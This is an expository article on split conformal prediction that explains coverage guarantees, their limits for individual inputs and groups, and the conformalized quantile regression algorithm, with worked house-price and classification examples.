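# Conformalized quantile regression and regularized adaptive prediction sets: distribution-free uncertainty for regression and classification

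## Prediction sets and the split conformal recipe

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for attaching a margin of error to a trained model's output. Most predictive models return a single answer, such as a house price or an image label, with no indication of how far off it might be. A conformal method returns a prediction set, which is a range of numbers (a prediction interval) or a collection of labels that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate this with three photographs of fox squirrels, each harder to recognise than the last. Their sets grow when the classifier is unsure or the image is hard, so the size of a set is also informative.

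Many models produce numbers that look like confidence levels, such as the probability an image classifier usually estimates for each label. Labels given a probability of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten, because the classifier may have fitted quirks of its training data. Conformal prediction corrects such numbers using a modest amount of fresh labelled data. The correction works for any model and at any sample size, and it is called distribution-free because it needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

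Two widely used versions of split conformal prediction are conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which produces intervals for numbers, and regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which produces sets of class labels. They differ in how they measure the misfit between a candidate answer and the model's output. The simplest measure, the distance between a candidate number and the predicted number, is enough to show how the split conformal recipe works and why its guarantee holds.

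### Coverage and exchangeability

Write X for an input, such as the description of a house, and Y for its true answer, such as the price. From X the method builds a prediction set C(X). Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The user decides beforehand how often the set may miss, and this permitted error rate is the miscoverage level, α. Setting α = 0.1 asks for 90% coverage. For a new pair (X, Y), the requirement is

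P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

A method that always returns every possible answer would meet this requirement, so the practical aim is to meet it with sets that are as small as possible.

The guarantee needs one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) give the example of sampling without replacement in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. If a surveyor picks houses at random from a town's register without repeats, each pick affects the next, yet every order of the same houses is equally likely. They also construct a pair of binary variables that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. The variables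 are dependent, because a 1 in first place makes a 0 in second place three times as likely as another 1, but swapping them does not change their joint distribution. House prices in a steadily rising market are not exchangeable, because the latest sale tends to be the highest.

### The recipe

If an interval's margin is the 90% point of the model's errors on its own training data, the interval will be too narrow, sometimes far too narrow. Training fits the model to the examples it sees, so its errors on them are smaller than its errors on new ones. A model flexible enough to memorise its training prices would have errors of zero there, so its intervals would have no width. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that such intervals "can grossly undercover".

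The remedy is a calibration set of n labelled examples that the user keeps out of training and uses only to set the margin. The recipe also needs a score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for an input x, with higher values for a worse fit. For a model f that predicts a number, the standard score is the absolute residual, |y − f(x)|. Split conformal prediction has four steps.

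1. Divide the labelled examples at random into a training part and a calibration set of n examples, and fit f on the training part alone.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true answer, Sᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)|.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If that position is larger than n, set q to infinity.
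4. For a new input X, return every answer y whose score |y − f(X)| is at most q. These answers form the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

Suppose a house-price model makes the following absolute errors on nine calibration houses, sorted and in thousands of dollars: 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 19, 40. For 80% coverage, α = 0.2, and the cutoff is the error at position ⌈(9 + 1) × 0.8⌉ = 8, which is 19. If the model values a new house at $300,000, the prediction interval runs from $281,000 to $319,000. The interval would be the same if the largest error were 400 instead of 40, because that error affects the cutoff only through its rank.

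The formula uses n+1 because using n can give too little coverage. With nine scores and α = 0.2 the two versions agree, but with ten scores n gives the eighth score, since 10 × 0.8 = 8, and n+1 gives the ninth, since ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9. The proof below implies that the eighth score would give coverage of only 8/11, about 73%, while the ninth would give 9/11, about 82%. The correction also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. For 95% coverage with the nine houses, the position would be ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there is no tenth score, so only the whole number line would guarantee that coverage. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

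How much data to hold back beyond that minimum is a matter of judgement. Lei and colleagues split their data in half for simplicity, but say that a complicated model may need more than half for training. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of around 500 examples for an image classifier.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let Sₙ₊₁ = |Y − f(X)| be the new example's score, computed with its true answer Y. We can't compute this score at prediction time because Y is unknown, but the proof only requires that it exists. By step 4, C(X) contains Y exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, so the coverage is P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q).

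The n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable. The model f was fitted on the training part, which contains none of these n+1 examples, so we can treat f as a fixed function when scoring them. Applying one fixed function to each of n+1 exchangeable examples gives n+1 exchangeable scores. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal. When the scores are sorted from smallest to largest, the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the n+1 positions. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, who introduced the split recipe in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), explain this by imagining that the data arrive in two stages, first as an unordered heap of n+1 examples and then through a random shuffle that determines which example is the new one. Whatever is in the heap, each example has the same chance, 1/(n+1), of being the new one.

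Write k for ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and take k ≤ n, since an infinite threshold covers everything. The new score is below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its position in the full line-up is k or lower. In position k it sits just under that calibration score, and in position k+1 just over it. Since k of the n+1 equally likely positions lead to coverage,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n+1).

Both bounds follow from the rounding. Rounding up never lowers a number and raises it by less than one, so k is at least (n+1)(1−α) and less than (n+1)(1−α) + 1. Dividing by n+1 gives

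1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

In the example, the nine calibration scores divide the number line into ten gaps, and the new score is equally likely to fall into each. Eight of the gaps lie below 19, so coverage is exactly 80%. With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 451 and coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

Ties don't affect the lower bound, because a new score equal to the threshold still counts as covered, but they can push coverage above the upper bound. If every answer has a score of 1, for example, the threshold is 1, every answer enters the set, and coverage is 100% whatever level the user requested. Lei and colleagues, who added the upper bound to the already standard lower bound, therefore assumed that the scores have a continuous distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates handle the general case by adding to the upper bound the probability that the new score equals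 one of the calibration scores. For residuals of a continuous quantity, that probability is usually zero. Where it isn't, adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores breaks the ties.

The probability in these statements averages over random draws of both the calibration set and the new example, so coverage with a particular calibration set can be somewhat above or below the target.

Coverage in the earliest experiment was higher than the theory predicts. Papadopoulos and colleagues applied the recipe to the Boston Housing data, 506 records of house values, using ridge regression (a linear method that penalises large coefficients). They split the data 100 times into 382 training, 99 calibration and 25 test examples. With 99 calibration examples, n+1 is 100, so coverage of exactly 90%, 95% or 99% is attainable. At a target of 90%, their intervals contained the true value between 93.6%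 and 97.7% of the time, depending on the version of ridge regression. They read this as confirmation of the theory, which is right for the lower bound. But without ties the coverage should have averaged 90%, and 2,500 test predictions leave too little sampling noise to explain a surplus of 3.6 to 7.7 points. The implementation or the reporting probably differed from the recipe as they described it. Later results are closer to the target. In a simulation in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019), split conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 91.4% of test points, and Lei and colleagues report coverage tightly concentrated around the target throughout their experiments.

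### What a bad model costs

The proof does not assume that f is accurate, so the guarantee holds even for a model that predicts a price of zero for every house. The scores are then the house prices. If the eighth smallest of nine calibration prices is 450, every new house gets the interval from −450 to 450. Intervals built this way contain the true price 80% of the time, but they are too wide to be useful.

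Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point for classification with a score that is random noise. Each label, right or wrong, then passes the threshold with probability about 1 − α. At α = 0.1, the prediction set is a random selection of about 90% of all labels, and it contains the true label at the guaranteed rate only because it is that large.

A better model therefore gives smaller sets, because smaller residuals on the calibration set lead to a smaller threshold and shorter intervals. Lei and colleagues prove a large-sample version of this. If the fitted model converges to the true average of Y given X, the split conformal interval converges to the shortest interval one could build knowing the true average and the noise distribution. Their result assumes, among other things, that the noise has the same distribution at every input. The coverage guarantee holds without this assumption, but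 the width of the intervals depends heavily on it.

The proof requires that the calibration examples had no influence on f. If a user picks the best of several models by their errors on the calibration set and then computes the threshold from the same errors, the proof can no longer treat f as fixed. The calibration scores are then likely to be a little too small, for the same reason that training errors are.

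### Origins

The idea began with classification. In *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper put online in 2013, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) wanted to measure confidence in the predictions of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a subset of the training examples called support vectors. They added each new example to the training data with each of the two possible labels in turn, refitting the machine each time. A label looked implausible if it made the new example one of only a few support vectors. They stated their argument for independent draws but noted that it required only exchangeability. Their method was an early form of full conformal prediction, which refits the model on all the data plus the new example for every candidate answer and so needs no separate calibration set.

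For a numerical answer, full conformal prediction in effect requires fitting the model infinitely many times. Papadopoulos and colleagues replaced these fits with a single fit and a calibration set, and called the method an "inductive confidence machine". The word "conformal" came from Glenn Shafer in 2003. The drawback of the split method is that the model trains on fewer examples. In their comparison on the Boston housing data, its median 90% interval was $9,500 wide, against $7,500 for one version of the full method. At 99%, however, the split method's interval was narrower, at $15,600 against $18,800.

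### One width for every input

The interval in step 4 runs from f(X) − q to f(X) + q. Because q is the same for every X, every interval has width 2q, whether the response is easy or hard to predict. Papadopoulos and colleagues noted this in 2002, and Romano and colleagues call it "a major limitation".

Suppose half of all houses are easy to value, with absolute errors spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half are hard, with absolute errors spread evenly between 0 and 50. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the threshold is near 40, since that margin covers all of the easy houses and 80% of the hard ones, for an average of 90%. Every house gets an interval 80 wide, which is four times the width needed to cover all of the easy houses but too narrow to cover 90% of the hard ones. Margins of 9 for the easy houses and 45 for the hard ones would cover 90% of each kind, with an average width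 of 54.

Changing the score solves this problem. The rank argument holds for any score function that stays fixed while scoring the calibration and new examples, so |y − f(x)| can be replaced without losing the coverage guarantee. The choice of score determines the shape and size of the sets. Papadopoulos and colleagues divided the residual by σ(x), an estimate of the model's typical error at x, obtained by fitting a second ridge regression to the logarithm of the errors. The interval becomes f(X) ± q·σ(X), which is wide where the model tends to be wrong and narrow where it tends to be right. On a simulated data set about customers turned away from busy banks, this cut the median width at 95% coverage from 0.39 to 0.28. On the Boston data the gain was mostly slight, and at 90% coverage two of the three versions of the model gave marginally wider intervals.

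Romano and colleagues compared the three approaches on simulated data with uneven noise and some outliers, at a 90% coverage target. With the plain residual as the score, every interval had length 2.91. Scaling the residual by the estimated local error reduced the average length only to 2.86. CQR, whose score measures the distance from an estimated pair of quantiles, reduced it to 1.99, with coverage of 91.06% against 91.4% for the plain residual.

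## What the coverage guarantee promises and what it leaves out

Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage for any score, meaning coverage averaged over all calibration sets and all inputs. In practice a user has one calibration set, and a patient or a house buyer cares about one input. More calibration data reduces the risk from an unlucky calibration set, but it does not help inputs that the method covers poorly. The guarantee also applies to one predicted quantity at a time, not to several jointly.

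### Coverage with a single calibration set

Someone who calibrates once and then makes thousands of predictions uses the same threshold q for all of them. If the calibration set happens to contain too many easy examples, q is too low and coverage across those predictions falls below the target. When the examples are independent draws and the scores have a continuous distribution, we can calculate how often this happens and how far coverage falls.

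Let F(s) be the probability that a new example has a score of at most s. Once q is fixed, the coverage is F(q). The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so the coverage is F evaluated at that score. Applying F to a draw from its own distribution gives a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F preserves the order of the scores. The coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. It lies near a value t when one number falls near t, k−1 numbers fall below it and n−k fall above it, so its density is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹(1−t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This is a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. With l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋, which equals n+1−k,

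coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(n+1−l, l).

Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. The coverage distribution has mean k/(n+1), the marginal coverage from the rank argument, and variance about α(1−α)/(n+2). The formula doesn't depend on the model or the score. At α = 0.1 it gives the following values.

| Calibration examples | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 95% of calibration sets | Calibration sets with coverage below 90% |
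|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 2.96 points | 83.6% to 95.1% | 45% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.95 points | 88.1% to 91.8% | 48% |
| 10,000 | Beta(9001, 1000) | 0.30 points | 89.4% to 90.6% | 50% |

At any calibration set size n, nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below the target, but the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes.

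Independence matters here because exchangeability, though enough for marginal coverage, does not ensure that the empirical distribution of the calibration scores approaches the true one. The result is also specific to split conformal prediction. For full conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which nearly a fraction α of data sets give zero coverage on future examples.

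A user can also ask for at least 90% coverage from their own calibration set, with 90% confidence. This requires a threshold further up the sorted list of scores. If the threshold is the j-th smallest score, coverage falls below 0.9 exactly when at least j of the n uniform numbers lie below 0.9, which is a binomial probability. With n = 1,000, the lowest position that keeps this probability under 10% is the 913th, against the 901st in the ordinary recipe, and average coverage rises to 91.2%. Vovk also gives a cruder formula that avoids the binomial calculation by running the ordinary recipe with α reduced by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the acceptable chance of falling short. In this example it selects the 935th score. The high-confidence version also needs more data than the ordinary recipe, with at least 22 examples required for a finite threshold, because 0.9²² is the first power of 0.9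 below 10%.

### Reading the coverage on a test set

With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the bounds on marginal coverage are 90% and 90.1%. The coverage observed on one test set can fall outside these bounds because they describe an average over many calibration sets and new examples, while a test run has one calibration set and a limited number of test examples.

The number of covered test examples follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for both sources of variation. Given the calibration set, the number is binomial, with a success probability drawn from the Beta distribution above. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test examples, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so anything from about 87% to 93% is unsurprising. The observed coverage falls between the two bounds only if the sets cover exactly 900 of the 1,000 test examples, which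 happens in about 3% of runs.

To check an implementation, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend pooling the calibration and test scores, reshuffling them many times and averaging the observed coverage. Over 100 reshuffles of this size, the average has a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so an average of 89% would indicate an error in the code, but a single run at 89% would not.

Vovk's experiments on Spambase, a set of 4,601 messages labelled as email or spam, show how much single runs vary. He split the data at random eight times, with 999 calibration and 1,000 test examples, and set α to 5%. The error rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and averaged 5.75%. The beta-binomial formula gives a standard deviation of about 1 point for one run and 0.34 points for the average of eight, so the average was somewhat higher than expected. Vovk remarks that other random seeds usually gave lower error rates.

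### The smallest calibration set, and ties

The smallest calibration set that gives a finite threshold has 9 examples at α = 0.1 and 99 at α = 0.01, which is too few to make coverage dependable. At this size, the threshold is the largest of the n calibration scores, and the coverage follows a Beta(n, 1) distribution. With 9 examples and a 90% target, coverage falls below 80% with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. With 99 examples and a 99% target, it falls below 98% with about the same probability.

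Ties between scores can raise average coverage above the upper bound. They can also make coverage less likely to fall below a given level than it would be under the Beta distribution, but never more likely.

### Inputs that the average hides

Suppose 90% of houses are easy to value, with absolute errors spread evenly between 0 and $20,000, and 10% are hard, with errors spread evenly between 0 and $42,000. A threshold of $19,000 covers 95% of the easy houses and about 45% of the hard ones, so overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%, which meets the 90% target. Out of 1,000 houses, the intervals miss 45 of the 900 easy ones and 55 of the 100 hard ones. A larger calibration set would make the threshold estimate more precise but would not close this gap. The guarantee would also allow a method to cover every easy house and no hard ones.

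Coverage gaps between groups are easy to find when the groups are known. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest computing the observed coverage in each group and reporting the lowest. They also do this for groups defined by the size of the prediction set, and call the result size-stratified coverage. But the observed figures are noisy, so the lowest one tends to fall below the lowest true coverage. If 20 groups of 100 test examples each have a true coverage of 90%, the lowest observed figure will typically be about 84%.

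### Why no useful method covers every input

A stronger requirement is conditional coverage, P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution of the data and almost every input x. Methods can meet it when X takes only a few values that recur often. Several authors have proved that when X is continuous, so that no single value has positive probability, any method that meets it produces prediction sets too large to be useful.

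- In regression, Vovk showed that the prediction set at almost every x has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. In classification, each label belongs to the set with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.1, the expected set size is therefore at least 900.
- Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that around any such point, with probability 1, the lengths of the prediction sets have no upper limit, however small the neighbourhood.
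- Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restated the result in terms of averages: the expected length is infinite at almost every such x.

These results apply to every continuous input distribution, so a method cannot keep its intervals short on smooth data and widen them only on irregular data.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that a method with conditional coverage under every distribution must include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − α. Let P be a distribution, x an input that P produces with probability zero, and y any answer, even a billion-dollar price for a cottage. Let P′ be the distribution obtained by replacing a tiny fraction ε of the draws from P with the exact pair (x, y). Under P′, x has positive probability and its answer is always y, so conditional coverage requires the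 prediction set C(x) to contain y with probability at least 1 − α. But with probability at least 1 − nε, a sample of n examples from P′ contains none of the replacement pairs and is indistinguishable from a sample from P. So C(x) must also contain y with probability at least 1 − α − nε when the data come from P. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this bound becomes 1 − α, and it holds for every answer because y was arbitrary. A method that ignores the data, returning every answer with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise, achieves the same coverage.

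Computers store rounded numbers, so stored inputs are not continuous. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Duchi and others that extends the impossibility result to inputs that can repeat, but only extremely rarely. Repetition helps only when the calibration data contain the same input many times. Similar impossibility results hold for estimating the mean or median of Y at a given input, as *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) notes.

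Vovk cites a method that achieves conditional coverage under the assumption that the data follow a linear model with normal noise. Lei and Wasserman's method approaches it as the sample grows, provided the distribution is smooth.

### Asking for every large group

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would avoid the problem, namely coverage of 1 − α in every group of inputs that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to run the ordinary conformal procedure with α replaced by αδ. Even if all the misses fall in one group of size δ, the miscoverage there is at most αδ/δ = α. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, this method requires 99% coverage overall.

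They proved that no method can do essentially better. Let L(p) be the shortest average interval length that gives marginal coverage p when the distribution is known. Any method that meets the group requirement for every distribution has, on continuous inputs, an expected length of at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of [(1−α)/(1−cα)] × L(1−cαδ).

At c = 1 this is the length of the crude solution. Smaller values of c correspond to using even wider intervals but occasionally returning an empty one. For normal noise with a constant standard deviation σ and α = δ = 0.1, the minimum is at c = 1 and equals 5.15σ. An ordinary 90% interval in the same setting has length 3.29σ and, if the model is accurate, already covers 90% at every input. The guarantee for all groups therefore makes the intervals 57% longer even when coverage is already the same at every input.

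Requiring 90% coverage in every group makes prediction sets very large because "every group" includes groups that no one would think to define. When inputs are continuous, a group can consist of scattered points whose answers all happen to be extreme. To cover 90% of such a group, a method must include extreme answers in its prediction sets everywhere.

### Separate thresholds for chosen groups

The user can guarantee coverage within groups of inputs, such as age bands, by choosing the groups without looking at the calibration data. Each group gets its own threshold, computed from its calibration scores and applied to new inputs in that group. Calibration examples in the same group as a new input are exchangeable with it, so the rank argument works inside each group and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α there. For the houses above, the thresholds would be 18 for the easy ones and 37.8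 for the hard ones. Both kinds would then have 90% coverage, and the average width would rise only from 38 to 40.

Guaranteeing coverage in each group requires more calibration data, because the number of examples in each group now matters, not just the total. At α = 0.1, a group with fewer than nine examples gets an infinite threshold. Each group needs 1,000 examples to bring coverage in every group within about two percentage points of 90% for most calibration sets. If the smallest group is 1% of the population, this requires about 100,000 examples in total. Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100.

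Lei and Wasserman proposed dividing the input space into small cells and guaranteeing coverage in each one. Smaller cells bring the guarantee closer to conditional coverage, but they quickly require more data. Five features, each cut into ten intervals, give 100,000 cells, and putting nine examples in each would take 900,000 examples even if the data were spread evenly.

Groups may also overlap, as women and people over 60 do. Barber and colleagues handle this by giving each input the largest threshold among the sufficiently large groups that contain it. The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension of the family of groups, which is the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. If the family consists of all balls in a space of d features, which represent neighbourhoods of similar inputs, the VC dimension is d + 1. When the noise is the same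 at every input, the intervals are nearly as short as possible if the VC dimension is far below δn/log²(n). With ten features, δ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the VC dimension is 11 and δn/log²(n) is about 12, so 10,000 examples are too few to meet this condition. Barber and colleagues add that finding the largest threshold may be computationally infeasible for some families.

### Separate thresholds for classes

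In classification, the groups can be the true labels. A new input's label is unknown, so the method compares each candidate label's score with that label's threshold. This guarantees that, for inputs of any given class, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

In Vovk's spam experiment, a single threshold with a 5% error target gave error rates of 3.64% on ordinary email and 9.06% on spam, averaged over eight splits. Using a separate threshold for each class changed the rates to 5.10% and 5.15%, but raised the share of messages that received both labels from 0.41% to 1.15%. Separate thresholds also allow a different error target for each class, which is useful here because losing a real email is worse than letting spam through.

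When each class is calibrated separately at α = 0.1, any class with fewer than nine calibration examples enters every prediction set. To avoid this, a problem with 1,000 classes needs at least 9,000 calibration examples, and far more if some classes are rare. If 300 of the classes have fewer than nine, every set contains at least 300 labels.

One response is to pool similar classes. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) describes a 2023 method by Ding and others that clusters classes with similar score distributions and computes one threshold per cluster. With 1,000 classes and five examples of each, thresholds for individual classes would all be infinite, while 50 clusters of 20 classes would have 100 scores each. Some labelled data must be set aside to form the clusters, because the calibration scores should not determine their own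 groups. The guarantee is also weaker because it holds only for each cluster as a whole, so a class with higher scores than the rest of its cluster will have lower coverage.

### Macro-coverage

Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a guarantee for macro-coverage, the plain average of the coverage rates of all classes. For example, in a classifier for 100 plant species, ten common species might account for 95% of photographs. If the prediction sets cover the common species 94% of the time and the 90 rare ones 20% of the time, marginal coverage is 90.3%, but macro-coverage is only 27.4%.

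The method gives every class the same total weight, divided equally among its calibration examples. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α plus a small correction, which is the largest weight on any single example. If a class has no examples, its weight goes on an infinite score. With 1,000 classes, the correction is at most 0.001, so a total weight of 0.901 on finite scores is enough for a finite threshold at a 90% target. One example from each of 901 classes can provide that weight, whereas class-wise thresholds need nine examples from each of the 1,000 classes to all be finite.

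This guarantee is weaker and so easier to achieve. It would hold even if 900 classes had full coverage and 100 had none. Users may choose the class weights after seeing how many examples each class has, so they can give zero weight to classes with no examples, but the guarantee then doesn't apply to those classes. Using the larger of the weighted and marginal thresholds guarantees marginal coverage as well.

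Macro-coverage also changes which prediction sets are smallest. The smallest sets include each label whose probability given the input, divided by the class's overall frequency, exceeds a cutoff, so a rare species is included at a lower probability than a common one.

### Guarantees over a family of reweightings

A group gives every input either full weight or none. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) work with a more general condition, which *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) presents as

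E[h(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0.

Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} equals 1 when the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise, and h is a function of the input. If h is never negative, the condition means coverage is 1 − α in a population where each input counts in proportion to h(X). A constant h gives marginal coverage, and an h equal to 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage in that group. If h is the patient's age, coverage is 1 − α in a population where an 80-year-old counts twice as much as a 40-year-old. Such an h can also describe some forms of distribution shift, where the mix of inputs changes after calibration.

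The user must restrict h to a chosen family, because requiring the condition for every function would amount to conditional coverage at every input. The thresholds can come from a quantile regression fitted to the calibration scores, which estimates, as a function of the input, the value below which a chosen fraction of the scores fall. If the family contains only group indicators, this gives the separate group thresholds, and other functions make the threshold vary smoothly with the input.

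A family of functions that includes separate groups needs at least as much data as group-wise calibration, which requires at least nine examples per group at α = 0.1. Each additional function adds a coefficient to estimate from the same scores, so a family of a few broad trends, such as age and income, needs much less data than one that follows every local variation.

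## Conformalized quantile regression step by step

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts from a predicted range instead of a single number. A model estimates a low and a high quantile of the answer at each input, and calibration then moves both ends outward or inward by the same amount. The intervals are wider for inputs whose answers vary more, because the two estimates are farther apart there.

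### Conditional quantiles and the pinball loss

Houses that match the same description x still sell for different prices. Let F(y | x) be the probability that the answer is at most y when the input is x. The conditional quantile Q(τ | x) is the smallest y for which F(y | x) reaches τ. If 5% of the houses with a given description sell for $240,000 or less, the 5% quantile for that description is $240,000. The range between the true quantiles Q(α/2 | x) and Q(1−α/2 | x) has conditional coverage, meaning it contains the answer with probability at least 1 − α at every x. In practice, a model has to estimate these quantiles from data.

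Training with squared error produces estimates of the average answer. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978, which uses a different loss, the pinball loss. For a true answer y and an estimate z, it equals

τ(y − z) if y > z, and (1 − τ)(z − y) otherwise.

At τ = 0.95, an estimate that is $10,000 too low has a loss of 9,500, and one that is $10,000 too high has a loss of 500. The estimate with the lowest average loss is therefore one that the true value rarely exceeds.

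A short calculation shows that it is exactly the τ quantile. Fix x and raise z by a tiny amount d. With probability 1 − F(z | x) the answer lies above z, and the loss falls by τd. With probability F(z | x) it lies at or below z, and the loss rises by (1 − τ)d. The expected change is

d × [(1 − τ)F(z | x) − τ(1 − F(z | x))] = d × [F(z | x) − τ].

As z increases, the expected loss falls while F(z | x) is below τ and rises once it is above τ, so the minimum is at Q(τ | x). A function that minimises the average loss over all inputs must minimise the expected loss at almost every input, so it is the conditional quantile function. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error and its minimiser is the median. Angelopoulos and Bates note that a modeller can turn almost any predictor into a quantile estimator by replacing its loss with this one.

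### One network with two final units

Romano and colleagues train a single network to estimate both the α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles. It has two shared layers of 64 units each, followed by one output unit for each quantile. The training loss is the sum of the two outputs' pinball losses. For data with 18 features, this network has 5,506 parameters, only 130 of them in the output units. Training a separate network for each quantile would require 10,882 parameters in total.

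Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2019) developed a similar method at the same time in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*. They add a third output unit for the median, so the network also returns a point prediction, and they note that users can attach these units to an already trained network.

### Why the raw interval carries no guarantee

The calculation above concerns the expected loss over the whole population, but training minimises the average loss over a finite sample. For some models, statisticians have proved that the estimates converge to the true quantiles as the sample grows. Convergence alone does not determine how far off the coverage is at a given sample size.

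Quantile regression intervals tend to cover too few new answers. In *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied a case that should favour quantile regression, in which the answers follow a linear model plus noise, the fitted model is also linear, and there are many more training examples than features. They proved that with d features and N training examples, a fitted upper quantile at level τ covers only about τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/N of new answers when d/N is small. With ten examples per feature, a 90% quantile covers about 86%. Lower quantiles have the same bias. At the same ratio, an interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles has 9.5% of answers beyond each end instead of 5%, according to the formula, so it covers about 81%.

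The bias comes from errors in the fitted coefficients, which make the estimate too high at some inputs and too low at others. Outcomes become rarer towards the tail of a bell-shaped distribution, so the coverage lost where the estimate is too low exceeds the coverage gained where it is too high.

Bai and colleagues show that when a linear model has more features than training examples, gradient descent leads to a fit that passes through every training answer. About half of new answers then fall below the fit, whatever the requested quantile level. The fitted lower and upper quantiles are the same function, so the raw interval has zero width.

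### The CQR algorithm

CQR applies the split conformal recipe to the raw interval. Write lo(x) and hi(x) for the fitted lower and upper quantiles.

1. Set aside n calibration examples at random, and fit lo and hi on the rest.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example, Sᵢ = max(lo(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ, Yᵢ − hi(Xᵢ)).
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold q.
4. For a new input X, return the interval from lo(X) − q to hi(X) + q.

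The score is the distance from the answer to the nearer end of the raw interval [lo, hi], positive outside the interval and negative inside it. If the raw interval is [3, 7], an answer of 8 has a score of 1, an answer of 2.5 has a score of 0.5, and an answer of 6 has a score of −1. The midpoint, 5, has the lowest possible score, −2. An answer y has a score of at most q exactly when lo − y ≤ q and y − hi ≤ q, that is, when y lies between lo − q and hi + q. Step 4 therefore returns every answer with a score of at most q, as in any split conformal method.

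A threshold of 0.5 widens [3, 7] to [2.5, 7.5], and a threshold of −0.3 narrows it to [3.3, 6.7]. The threshold's sign depends on how many calibration answers the raw intervals contain. With nine calibration examples and α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest score. Suppose the sorted scores are −1.8, −1.5, −1.1, −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.1, 0.5 and 1.2. The raw intervals contain seven of the nine answers, and the threshold of 0.5 widens every interval just enough to contain an eighth. If the raw intervals had contained eight answers and the eighth smallest score had been −0.3, CQR would have narrowed every interval. A score that was zero for every answer inside the interval could never narrow the intervals, because its threshold would never be negative.

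Training fixes lo and hi before calibration, so the rank argument for split conformal prediction still applies. CQR therefore has the same lower and upper coverage bounds as the plain residual score.

### An old recipe with a new score

That proof's brevity prompted an objection from an anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where Romano and colleagues published CQR. The reviewer argued that the general recipe was already valid for any regression algorithm and any score, that CQR merely combined it with quantile regression, and that the proofs looked identical.

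The objection is right about coverage, since CQR's guarantee is a special case of a known one. But every score has that guarantee, even one made of random noise, so coverage is not a reason to propose a new score. A good score yields short intervals that widen where the response varies more. The area chair for Romano and colleagues' submission responded that conformal prediction had not fully dealt with uneven noise in twenty years, and that working out the quantile idea in detail was a good contribution.

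The main earlier approach scales the residual by an estimated local error σ(x). Romano and colleagues point out that this estimate comes from training errors, which are too small. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, σ(x) is a poor estimate of its errors on new inputs. CQR avoids estimating σ(x) by fitting the quantiles directly.

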